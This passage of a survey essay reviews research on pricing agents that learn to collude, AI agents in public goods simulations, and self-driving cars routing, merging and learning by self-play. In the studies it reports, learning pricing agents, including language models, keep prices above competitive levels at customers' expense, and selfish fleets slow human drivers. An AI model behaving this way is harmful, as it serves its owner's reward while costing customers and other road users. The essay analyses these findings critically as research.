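Calvano and colleagues argue that the agents keep prices high by punishing each other. When they forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This made the original cut unprofitable. In a typical setting, considering only the situations that came up, both agents were playing a best response to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, an agent gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not playing the best response.

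Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the high prices and the reaction to a price cut. They then froze the agents' policies and ran further tests, which make punishment look like the wrong explanation:

- They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other agent responded with a price cut, much as it did after being undercut.
- In 914 pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states. Prices would therefore recover after any disturbance, whatever caused it.
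- They paired the agents with a programmed seller that kept its price high until undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it.

They also calculated the most profitable way for each agent to play against its partner's frozen policy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best plan, which could involve several price changes, raised profits by 17.5% on average. The agents never found it because they had stopped exploring.

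The 17.5% is hard to reconcile with the 0.2% in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the original check considered only one price change at a time, after which the agent returned to its learned policy. This would explain most of the difference. They also trained their agents under a somewhat different regime, but when they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

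The dispute matters more to courts than to customers, who pay the same high price either way. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), coordination without communication is generally lawful, and the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have involved some form of agreement. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by its punishment strategies rather than by high prices. Such a test could miss agents that keep prices high without punishing anyone.

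### Would collusion survive a new partner?

Pricing agents that cooperate with their training partner often fail to cooperate with agents they didn't train with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. Agents scored 0.669 with their own partners but 0.134 with agents from other training runs. A designer who wanted a cooperative team would count this as a serious weakness, as in the Melting Pot tests, but it protects customers by keeping prices closer to the competitive level.

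The safeguard is probably temporary. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their agents and let them continue learning, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The safeguard also depends on what the agents can observe. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion carried over to new partners if each agent could see only its own last price.

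The way agents learn also affects their prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes trained agents to maximize only immediate profit and found that prices fell to the competitive level if the agents also updated their profit estimates for prices they had not charged. An agent that learns only from the price it charged may never discover that undercutting would have earned it more.

### How fast, and in which markets?

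In the original experiments, agents with learning and exploration rates at the midpoint of the tested ranges took 850,000 periods to settle. If sellers changed prices once an hour, this would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open issue, though prices began to rise much earlier. A firm could train its agent in a simulation first, but the results with strangers suggest that two agents trained separately would not collude when they first met.

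*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. In those runs, each agent played a best response to the other.

In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in simulated markets. The models did not have to learn pricing from scratch, and they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small differences in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. An owner could therefore shift the balance between profit and customers' interests by changing a sentence in the instructions, perhaps without meaning to.

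It is less clear how far the simulations apply to real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that many firms set prices with it. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms can produce similar results. In one study that the 2021 review describes, profits fell quickly as more firms joined the market, but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms.

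The number of available prices also has a large effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without training the agents longer, the average score on their price scale fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Real sellers can usually choose among far more than 15 prices, so the original experiment may overstate the problem.

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. A 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised profit margins only in markets with more than one station, as *Learning to Charge More* notes. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without local competitors should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, but it does not show what the software had learned or whether it punished price cuts. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size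 of the threat in other markets as still disputed.

### Who decides how cooperative an agent is?

A pricing agent serves its owner, who has little reason to include customers in the agent's reward. A government could instead set the balance between owners' and customers' interests. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three policies: agents that must always cooperate, agents whose owners control them, and agents that copy people.

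The study is an evolutionary simulation in which the "people" are 1,024 simulated players, each with a fixed probability of contributing to a common pool. Players with higher payoffs leave more copies in the next generation, and occasional mutations introduce new probabilities. The AI agents do not learn. The simulation ran for 10,000 generations, with 100 repetitions of each condition.

In each game, a central player and four neighbours play the pool game from the discussion of punishment, with a multiplier of r instead of 3. AI agents replace a share ρ of the neighbours. Only the central player's payoff counts towards its success, so nobody in the simulation loses anything when an AI agent contributes.

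Forcing the agents to contribute did not make the players contribute more. A player gets back r/5 of its own contribution whatever the others do, so it loses by contributing unless r is at least 5. Having more contributors in the group raises everyone's payoff but doesn't change this condition.

**Owner control.** Each player also had a second probability, which set how often the AI agents around it contributed. The players evolved to make the agents contribute while defecting themselves. With r = 3 and four agents as neighbours, a player gets 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 if it defects and 3 × 5/5 − 1 = 2 if it contributes, so it has no reason to add to what its agents provide.

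**Mimicry.** When the agents copied the central player, contributing paid at much lower values of r. A player that contributes then adds its own token and an average of 4ρ tokens from the agents that copy it. Its return is r(1 + 4ρ)/5 for a cost of 1, so it does better by contributing if

r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ).

The threshold falls from 5 with no agents to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are agents, and to 1 when all of them are. In the simulations, players began to cooperate at about these values.

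This effect depends on somebody else paying for the agents' contributions. If the player had to pay for every agent that copied it, its cost would rise from 1 to 1 + 4ρ, and the threshold would go back to 5. Hintze and Adami give the example of a self-driving car that lets another driver merge, and say that its waiting costs that driver nothing. But the waiting car may have a passenger, whom the model leaves out of the reward.

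If the agents belong to other people, each owner would also gain by turning off the mimicry whenever r is below 5. The policy therefore needs a rule that owners cannot evade, like the fixed rule for punishing defectors in the method by Tang and colleagues. In the simulation, every agent copies the one player whose payoff counts, but a real agent would have to decide whom to copy. If it copied the average behaviour of several people, each would have less influence over it and less reason to contribute. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that their agents observe and copy players without error, and that evolution driven by payoffs is a simplified model of how people behave.

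Owner control looks better in experiments with people. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared risk of loss. They cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants handed their decisions to artificial agents. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

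The two results are compatible. In the experiment, an agent played on its owner's behalf, whereas in the simulation an owner could use agents to contribute without giving anything up. The experiment's game was also more forgiving, since a group that missed its target risked losing what its members had held back.

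## Self-driving cars choosing routes

Every car on a busy road slows the others down, and a driver in a hurry has no reason to consider that delay. Congestion is therefore a social dilemma with thousands of players. Self-driving cars could ease it or make it worse, depending on whose travel time their designers include in the reward.

Traffic engineers compare two traffic patterns. In a user equilibrium, no driver could get there faster by switching routes if the other drivers kept theirs. In a system optimum, drivers' total travel time is as low as possible, though some may have a slower route than they would choose.

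### One short road and one long road

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Commuters drive from a suburb to a train station by one of two roads. The long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Since the short road is never slower, selfish drivers all take it, and everyone's trip lasts an hour. If half of them took the long road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would arrive in 30 minutes. The average trip in hours is

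x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.75.

The selfish drivers miss this optimum because of an externality. Suppose 80% of the traffic is on the short road. One more driver who joins it saves 12 minutes, but the drivers already there lose 48 minutes in total.

Suppose each driver on the short road faces a charge of β times the delay they impose on the others. On any road, this delay is x times the slope of the travel time. The slope here is 1, so the delay is x. Drivers compare x + βx with the hour on the long road, so traffic settles where the two are equal, at x = 1/(1 + β).

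| Weight β | Traffic on the short road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 1/2 | 67% | 46.7 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 33% | 46.7 minutes |

A weight of 1 gives the system optimum. With a weight of 2, too few cars use the short road, and the average trip rises to 7/9 of an hour, the same as with a weight of 1/2. This shows why too much concern for others can hurt, but it does not explain the simulations described below, where problems begin at weights well under 1.

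A city could collect the charge as a toll. At β = 1, this is a marginal-cost toll, which charges each driver for the delay they cause. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, explain that such tolls can bring any network to its system optimum if all drivers value time equally. They also point out that the usual argument for these tolls assumes the money is returned to drivers. In Pigou's example, a driver on the short road would spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes, so without a refund nobody would be better off than before.

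A designer can instead build the toll into a car's reward, so that nobody pays any money. The mathematics is the same, and *Providing slowdown information to improve selfish routing* (2022) notes that results about altruistic drivers often apply to tolls, and vice versa.

### When only some cars count the delay

A designer of automated cars cannot control what human drivers want. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, showed that when some cars choose routes based on the full delay they cause and the rest consider only their own travel time, traffic can be worse than if every car were selfish.

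Suppose half the traffic is automated. A shared road takes 60x minutes when a fraction x of all traffic uses it. Human drivers also have their own road, which always takes 30 minutes, and automated cars have one that always takes 58. If every car is selfish, the automated cars use the shared road, the humans use their own, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

If the automated cars choose routes by adding the delay they cause to their own travel time, the shared road counts as 60 minutes for each car, because the trip takes 30 minutes and adds 30 minutes in total to other drivers' trips. The automated cars therefore switch to their 58-minute road. Human drivers then fill the space until the shared road takes 30 minutes again. The average trip rises from 30 to 44 minutes, and no one's trip is shorter than before.

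Brown's theorem covers networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, partial altruism can raise total travel time to at most 1.5 times the selfish level when half the cars are altruistic, and 1.4 times when 40% are. The limit is higher if travel times rise more steeply. The harm disappears as the share of altruistic cars approaches zero or 100%.

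These are worst cases, and the example depends on roads open to only one kind of car. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that more altruistic cars never increase total travel time in the same class of networks if every driver can use every route. An ordinary street grid is not in this class, and its drivers have many origins and destinations, so neither theorem shows what would happen in a real town.

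### A social reward in Ingolstadt and Provins

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of this kind in simulations of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. They used SUMO, a traffic simulator that tracks each vehicle individually. The Ingolstadt simulation has 1,035 vehicles travelling between 306 pairs of places, and the Provins simulation has 523 vehicles and 517 pairs.

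Each simulated day, every vehicle makes one trip and chooses among four routes. For the first 300 days, all drivers are human and learn from their own travel times. Some of them then switch to automated cars, which keep their drivers' origins, destinations and departure times. These cars learn independently using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method. Before leaving, each car receives an estimated travel time for every route, based on earlier vehicles making the same trip. The cars train for 10,000 days, then drive for 100 test days without further learning.

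An automated car i receives the reward

r_i = −e_i − β m_i.

Here e_i is its own travel time, and m_i is the delay it causes to everybody else:

m_i = Σ_{j≠i} [e_j with car i − e_j without car i].

To calculate m_i, Psarou and colleagues rerun the same day without car i. Every other vehicle leaves at the same time and takes the same route, so any change in its travel time is due to the missing car. At β = 1, r_i is the difference reward for total travel time, because it equals the total without the car minus the total with it.

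The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed, compared with the all-human period, when 40% of the cars were automated. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three runs, in percentage points.

| Reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only (β = 0) | +1.66% (0.19) | −3.74% (0.75) | −0.50% (0.41) |
| With the social term (β = 0.1) | +1.06% (0.17) | −3.79% (0.71) | −0.88% (0.39) |

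Selfish automated cars saved time partly at the expense of human drivers. The social term removed about a third of the human drivers' loss, and the automated cars also did slightly better. They could gain because m_i includes the delay to other automated cars, so each car benefits when the others avoid delaying it.

Only the improvement for human drivers is clearly larger than the spread between runs. The automated cars' extra gain is 0.05 percentage points, with a standard deviation of more than 0.7. Psarou and colleagues say the pattern held in both cities, at every share of automated cars they tested and in every replication. If they compared the rewards on matched runs, the differences may be more reliable than they appear from the standard deviations, but three runs are still very few.

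The simulated human drivers also stopped learning when the automated cars arrived. Real drivers would notice if a road became emptier, and some would move onto it, as drivers do in the shared-road example. The simulation leaves out this response, so it might overstate how much automated cars can achieve through restraint.

### Why a larger weight made things worse

In Ingolstadt, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the human drivers' loss by another 0.1 percentage points. But the automated cars did 1.3 points worse and traffic as a whole did 0.5 points worse, which eliminated the overall gain over selfish routing. Psarou and colleagues also report poor results for the automated cars and for total traffic at a weight of 0.5 in Ingolstadt and 1 in Provins.

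A designer who cared mainly about equal treatment might still choose the larger weight. In Provins, a weight of 1 brought the travel times of human drivers and automated cars close together, even though total performance got worse.

The results got worse oddly early. In Pigou's example, every increase in β up to 1 brings traffic closer to the optimum. In the simulations too, a car with a weight of 1 should be able to raise its reward only by lowering total travel time. Human drivers filling the vacated roads can't be the cause, since the simulated humans no longer adapted.

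That leaves the learning itself as the most likely explanation. The social term adds up small changes in the trips of up to a thousand other vehicles, and these changes also depend on the routes hundreds of other learning cars try that day. A larger β gives this noise more influence over what each car learns. Psarou and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a better learning algorithm might make a larger β useful.

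### Rewarding only the most influential cars

Calculating the social term takes a lot of computation because it requires rerunning every training day once for each automated car. With about 414 automated cars and 10,000 days, that adds about 4.14 million simulations.

Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social term only to the cars whose route choices seemed to matter most. The other cars minimised only their own travel time. To measure each car's influence, they simulated 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes, calculated the average total travel time under each of the car's four routes, and took the standard deviation of the four averages. The simulation counts below include these 800,000 days, except in the last row, where the cars did not need to be ranked.

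| Cars with the social term | Human drivers | Automated cars with the term | Other automated cars | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential 50% | +1.17% | −3.51% | −4.05% | 2.9 million |
| Most influential 40% | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | 2.5 million |
| Most influential 10% | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | 1.2 million |
| Random 10% | +1.60% | −3.45% | −3.78% | 0.4 million |

When only the most influential 40% of automated cars had the term, human drivers kept about two-thirds of the benefit, with 40% fewer simulations. When only the top 10% had it, those cars were slightly slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the other automated cars saved more than 4%.

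Some of that gap may reflect which cars these were, because Psarou and colleagues do not report how the same cars did under selfish routing. The random group avoids this problem. In that group, cars with the social term saved about 0.3 percentage points less than the others. This difference is smaller than the spread between runs, but its direction is expected, because passengers gain when other cars show restraint and would prefer that their own car did not.

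### Two smaller tests

The same group had already tried the idea on a smaller scale in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025). Their network has two routes and 22 vehicles, ten of them automated. The shorter route has a yield sign, and the slightly longer one has priority. Travel times are shortest for everyone if all the vehicles take the shorter route, and this is also the only equilibrium, so selfish and common interests do not conflict.

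Selfish learners still failed to find it. After training with one of three algorithms, automated cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. With the social term, the averages fell to 57 to 59 seconds for automated cars and 51 to 52 for human drivers. The yield sign probably explains the difficulty. In one combination of route choices, a single car on the priority route delayed a car on the shorter route by 21 seconds. While many cars are still trying the priority route, the shorter one looks slow, and a selfish learner has little reason to return to it. The social term penalises the cars that cause the delay.

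In this network, even a weight of 200 did no harm. This weight isn't comparable with those in Ingolstadt, because the 2025 version limited each vehicle's contribution to the social term to between −1 and 1. Psarou and colleagues argue that the social term leaves the equilibrium unchanged at any positive weight, but their proof assumes that whatever is faster for a car is also better for the others, which is false in Pigou's example.

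The other test used the French town of Saint-Arnoult, with 111 vehicles, ten of them automated. The social term reduced total travel time by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is a third of the standard deviation under selfish routing. Six of the ten automated cars had shorter trips, and the ten together saved 7.2 seconds, but one car accounted for 7.1 of those seconds. The result is too small to count as evidence either way.

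### Do learning cars beat human drivers?

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tests how well automated cars learn to choose routes. It presents a benchmark with 29 real road networks and compares four learning algorithms in Saint-Arnoult, Provins and Ingolstadt. Two of the algorithms trained each car on its own travel time, and the other two, MAPPO and QMIX, trained all the automated cars on the fleet's travel time. Again, 40% of the vehicles were automated, and each algorithm was run three times in each town.

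The automated cars became faster than the human drivers had been in only 2 of the 36 runs, both with QMIX in Saint-Arnoult. In the better of these, their average trip fell from 3.15 to 3.12 minutes, or by about 2 seconds. The remaining human drivers' average trip rose to 3.25 minutes, about 6 seconds longer than before, and the town as a whole was worse off. The fleet had done what it was rewarded for, because its reward did not include the human drivers' travel times.

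The fleet did better with a much simpler rule, averaging 3.01 minutes in Saint-Arnoult when each automated car took the route that would be fastest on empty roads. This rule also beat all four learning algorithms in Provins and Ingolstadt, although in Ingolstadt it was slower than the human drivers' own choices.

Training was also slow. Each run took 6,000 simulated days, or more than 16 years of daily commuting. A single QMIX run took about 15 hours of computing for Saint-Arnoult and 152 for Ingolstadt, and extending the training to 20,000 days brought no real improvement. Cars could not reasonably learn this way on real streets. In Ingolstadt, the average trip had taken 4.2 minutes before QMIX training and took 1.2 minutes longer during it.

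In the 2026 study, by contrast, automated cars on the same Ingolstadt network became faster than the drivers they replaced. These cars used a different algorithm from those in the benchmark, trained for longer, and received travel-time estimates instead of a list of earlier drivers' choices. The human drivers in the benchmark always took the route they expected to be fastest, while those in the 2026 study chose partly at random, which may have made them easier to beat. No experiment has tested which of these differences explains the result.

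Even then, the effects are small. On a 4.2-minute trip, selfish automated cars would delay a human driver by about 4 seconds, and the social term would cut that delay by about 1.5 seconds. Both studies assume that the same people make the same trips at the same time every day, and that cars never change route on the way.

### Who could make competing fleets count the delay?

All these simulations leave out competing companies, which Akman and colleagues list as a limitation of their benchmark. Pigou's two-road example gives some idea of what competition would change. Suppose 60% of the traffic is human drivers, who all take the short road as long as it is faster. The remaining 40% are automated cars, and the table compares rules for routing them.

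| How automated cars choose | Human drivers | Automated cars, average | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car minimises its own time | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Two equal fleets each minimise their own total | 52 min | 54.7 min | 53.1 min |
| One fleet minimises its own total | 48 min | 54 min | 50.4 min |
| Each car counts the delay to everyone | 36 min | 60 min | 45.6 min |

A fleet operator already has a reason to count the delays its cars cause one another, so a single large fleet leaves the short road emptier than two smaller ones do. The operator has no reason to count the delays its cars cause human drivers. If it counted them, the average trip would be within a minute of the optimum, but its own passengers' trips would be 6 minutes longer. A company that voluntarily adopted the social reward would therefore risk losing customers to one that did not.

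An outside authority, most plausibly the city or national government that controls the roads, would therefore have to impose the social term. It could make the term a condition of a fleet's licence, but inspectors would then need access to each company's training code. Calculating the term also requires data on every vehicle in the simulation, including competitors' cars, and the authority is better placed to collect these data than any one company.

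Tolls avoid the need to inspect code, because a fleet that minimises time and money will take them into account. But a toll for the full delay each car causes would charge a large fleet for delays to its own cars, which it already counts, and so could push too many of them onto slower roads. Tolling only automated cars also recreates the mixed traffic that Brown studied, in which human drivers may fill the space that automated cars leave.

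## Self-driving cars merging, yielding and following

In the routing studies, cars affected one another only by adding to the traffic. At a junction or a merge, two cars need the same few metres of road at the same moment, and one has to yield. A shared objective does not determine which one, so the cars can block each other even when neither could gain at the other's expense.

### Who goes first?

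Suppose two cars meet where the road narrows to a single lane. Each car either goes or yields, and both receive the joint value of the result as their reward:

| | Other car yields | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | 5 |
| Go | 5 | −20 |

The two outcomes in which one car goes and the other yields are equally good, and the cars have to pick the same one. If they run the same software and cannot tell their roles apart, the best they can do is each go with the same probability p. The average reward is then 5(1 − p) − 20p for going and 5p for yielding. These are equal at p = 1/6, the symmetric equilibrium. At this probability, both cars yield in 25/36 of encounters (69%), they collide in 1/36 (3%), and one passes smoothly in only 28%.

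More training would not help, because 1/6 is also the best probability the two cars could share. If both use probability p, their average reward is 10p − 30p², which peaks at 0.83 when p = 1/6, far below the 5 they would get by taking turns.

If the cars try again after each stall with the same p, they need 1/(2p − p²) attempts on average, and the encounter ends in a collision with probability p/(2 − p). At p = 1/6, that means about 3 attempts and a 9% chance of a collision. At p = 1/50, the chance falls to 1%, but the cars need about 25 attempts. Real cars do better because each can detect the other starting to move and brake in time, but they still have to choose between waiting longer and taking more risk.

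Two cars can settle which goes first by using any difference that both can see and interpret the same way. A traffic light shows one car green and the other red, and neither has a reason to disobey. The car with the green light gets 5 by going and 0 by yielding, while the other gets 5 by yielding and −20 by going. A priority rule does the same without a signal, but only in situations that fit the rule. If four cars reach a crossroads together, for example, "give way to the right" requires all of them to wait. Cars can also use a difference that isn't in the law, such as which of them arrived first.

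Learning agents may settle on a convention of their own, which works only among agents that share it. Suppose one car has learned that the car on the right goes first, and the other has learned that the car on the left does. Depending on which car is on the right, both go or both yield. If the two cases are equally common, the cars average a payoff of −10, much worse than cars with no convention.

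### How much should a car count the other driver?

Giving both cars the joint value hides how they divide it. Suppose the car that goes first gets 4 and the one that yields gets 1. Both get 0 if both yield, and −10 if they collide. The totals are the same as before, but the equilibrium now depends on whose reward each car counts:

| Each car counts | Chance of going | Both yield | One passes | Collision |
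|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own reward | 4/15 | 54% | 39% | 7.1% |
| Both equally | 1/6 | 69% | 28% | 2.8% |
| Only the other car's reward | 1/15 | 87% | 12% | 0.4% |

When each car gives more weight to the other's reward, the cars collide less but stall more. The average total reward is highest when each car weights both rewards equally, but no weight brings it close to 5, because using the same weight for both cars does not distinguish one from the other.

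The weights also help predict how people will behave. In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues combined game theory with social value orientation, the angle that describes how someone weighs their own reward against others'. *RACE-SM* (2024) describes how they used this combination both to control an automated car and to estimate what human drivers intended. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) credits them with the argument that a car designed to maximise only its own payoff may fail to account for how people behave. If a car can tell that the driver ahead is the type in the table's last row, it can go first without much risk, so the estimate serves the same purpose as a priority rule.

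Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, learned the weight instead of choosing it. Each simulated car i trains on

r_i^C = cos(φ) r_i + sin(φ) r_i^N,

where r_i^N is the average reward of the cars within a fixed distance. At φ = 0° the car is selfish, at 90° it cares only about its neighbours, and at −90° it wants them to do badly. In a preliminary test on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained cars with random angles between 0° and 90°, then gave them all the same one. The share of successful trips peaked at a particular angle.

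Searching for the angle φ by hand is laborious, so the method draws each car's φ from a bell curve and learns the curve's mean and spread. It adjusts both using the chain rule, as LIO does for payments, but aims to raise the average reward of all the cars.

Peng and colleagues argue that cars trained only on their own rewards become aggressive, while cars trained on the sum of all cars' rewards may sacrifice themselves for the group, which real drivers do not do. Their method learns how much weight a car gives to its own reward and to the rewards of nearby cars. Counting only nearby cars probably helps with credit assignment, since a car's manoeuvre has little effect on traffic a kilometre away. They tested the method in five environments, including a tollgate and a parking lot, sometimes with more than 40 vehicles, and report that it did better than the existing methods they compared it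 with. But their goal was to simulate realistic traffic, so these results do not establish that the learned weights would suit a car among human drivers.

Behrad Toghi and colleagues studied merging in several papers in 2021. In one of them, *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, a vehicle tries to join a highway shared by automated and human-driven cars. The automated cars' reward has a "cooperation" term for other automated cars and a separate "sympathy" term for human drivers. The simulated humans act only in their own interest. A designer can therefore see whether the automated cars help everyone or only one another. The fleets in the routing benchmark did not make this distinction.

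*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) trained altruistic cars for 30,000 episodes and tested them in 3,000. With these cars on the highway, the merging vehicle joined safely and travelled about twice as far as it did without them. The result does not show how much the other cars lost by making room for it. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets a broader goal of maximising the distance travelled by all vehicles while avoiding collisions.

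*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) mentions a concern that people will gradually learn to bully cars that always cooperate. In the example above, if a driver knows the automated car will yield, the driver always goes and gets 4, while the car gets 1. The total of 5 is the highest possible, but the passenger in the automated car would wait at every junction.

### Learning to drive among copies

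The largest self-play experiment used none of these social terms. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its partners improve as it does. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way at Apple, using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on eight graphics processors. The same neural network controlled all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world, up to 150 in total.

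Each agent collected its own reward, which had nine terms. The agent gained reward for:

- reaching its waypoints and destination
- staying centred in its lane and aligned with it
- moving forward.

Each agent lost reward for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking time. The time penalty did not apply while the agent stood still, which made it more willing to wait at junctions. The reward did not include other agents' travel time or comfort, so agents had reason to make way for each other mainly because both would lose reward in a collision.

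Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied driving styles by giving each agent different weights on these terms. Some agents drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. An agent could see its own weights but not anyone else's, so it had to be ready for any style. Up to 5% of agents sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned from sharing the road with these degraded agents, but not from their own experience. The variety may also have helped because two cars with different reward weights, sizes and speeds are less likely to get stuck in a perfectly symmetrical encounter.

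The policy learned to merge. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the farthest lane still sometimes failed to get across. After 90 million km, all of them got through without incident.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best previous result on each. One benchmark starts from recorded traffic and uses simple programmed drivers. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios there. The researchers reviewed the recordings and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five cases.

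In the best-known result, from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, simulated cars drove an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. The researchers cite a US average of one police-reported crash every 829,000 km. But every other road user in the simulation was a copy of the same policy, with reward weights that put safety first, so the figure measures how well the policy cooperates with itself. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from cameras. The researchers acknowledge that claims about real roads can't be made until someone transfers such a policy to a physical car.

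### Whose conventions do the cars learn?

An attempt to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, shows how far a self-taught convention can differ from the law. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a detailed map of the city. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The two would have collided if neither had changed speed.

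There were no collisions, but in 59% of encounters the main-road car yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way line from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter. The reward did not penalise cars for ignoring the line, so they evidently settled the order in some other way. This works well when the cars are copies of one another. But a human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and in more than half of these encounters the side-road car would also try to go first.

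The cars also relied too much on others to cooperate. In tests among programmed drivers, one would sometimes pull out to overtake while another vehicle was approaching. Both braked in time, but then neither made way, so they stayed blocked.

Sisask and colleagues also varied the weight each car gave to avoiding collisions, spreading the weights evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of the cars had a weight below 0.1, so about 19% of random pairs would include at least one of them, but such pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. The other car's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful car cannot always prevent a crash if the other does not try to avoid it.

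On one benchmark, their policy scored about 30 out of 100, while Apple's scored 93. Their policy was about a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on far less experience, which could explain part of the difference. More training would not necessarily teach it the traffic code, though, because the reward does not favour the legal convention over any other that avoids crashes.

Designers can take the missing convention from human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave cars a reward of +1 for reaching their destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Before self-play, they trained a separate policy, the anchor, to imitate a small amount of recorded human driving. During self-play, they penalized each car for action probabilities that differed from the anchor's. The anchor only has to give the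 human way of driving a slight advantage over equally good alternatives, so it does not need to drive well.

The test placed one trained car among recordings of human traffic. The first row is self-play without human data.

| Human driving data | All collisions | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
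| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play training cut the car's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. A policy that only imitated people caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios, even when trained on 52 days of recordings. In one example from Cornelisse and colleagues, the car trained by self-play alone drives through a narrow gap, while the car anchored to human driving waits for the others to pass.

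Total collisions fell less than collisions the car caused, because those it did not cause rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. One possible reason is that the recorded drivers cannot react. If the car stops to let someone pass, a recorded driver behind it may run into it where a real one would have braked. Because recorded drivers never adjust to the car, the test also cannot detect bullying or a standoff.

*SPACeR* (2025) also identifies divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, and uses a large model of human driving for part of the reward. Self-play may not always be worth the extra effort. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learning car in its traffic with versions trained alongside up to ten copies of themselves. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, although they trained for twice as many updates.

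### Smoothing traffic on a highway

On a crowded highway, when one driver brakes a little too hard, the next driver brakes even harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards through the traffic. An automated car can damp the wave by keeping a steady speed and leaving enough room ahead to absorb the braking, and most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind it.

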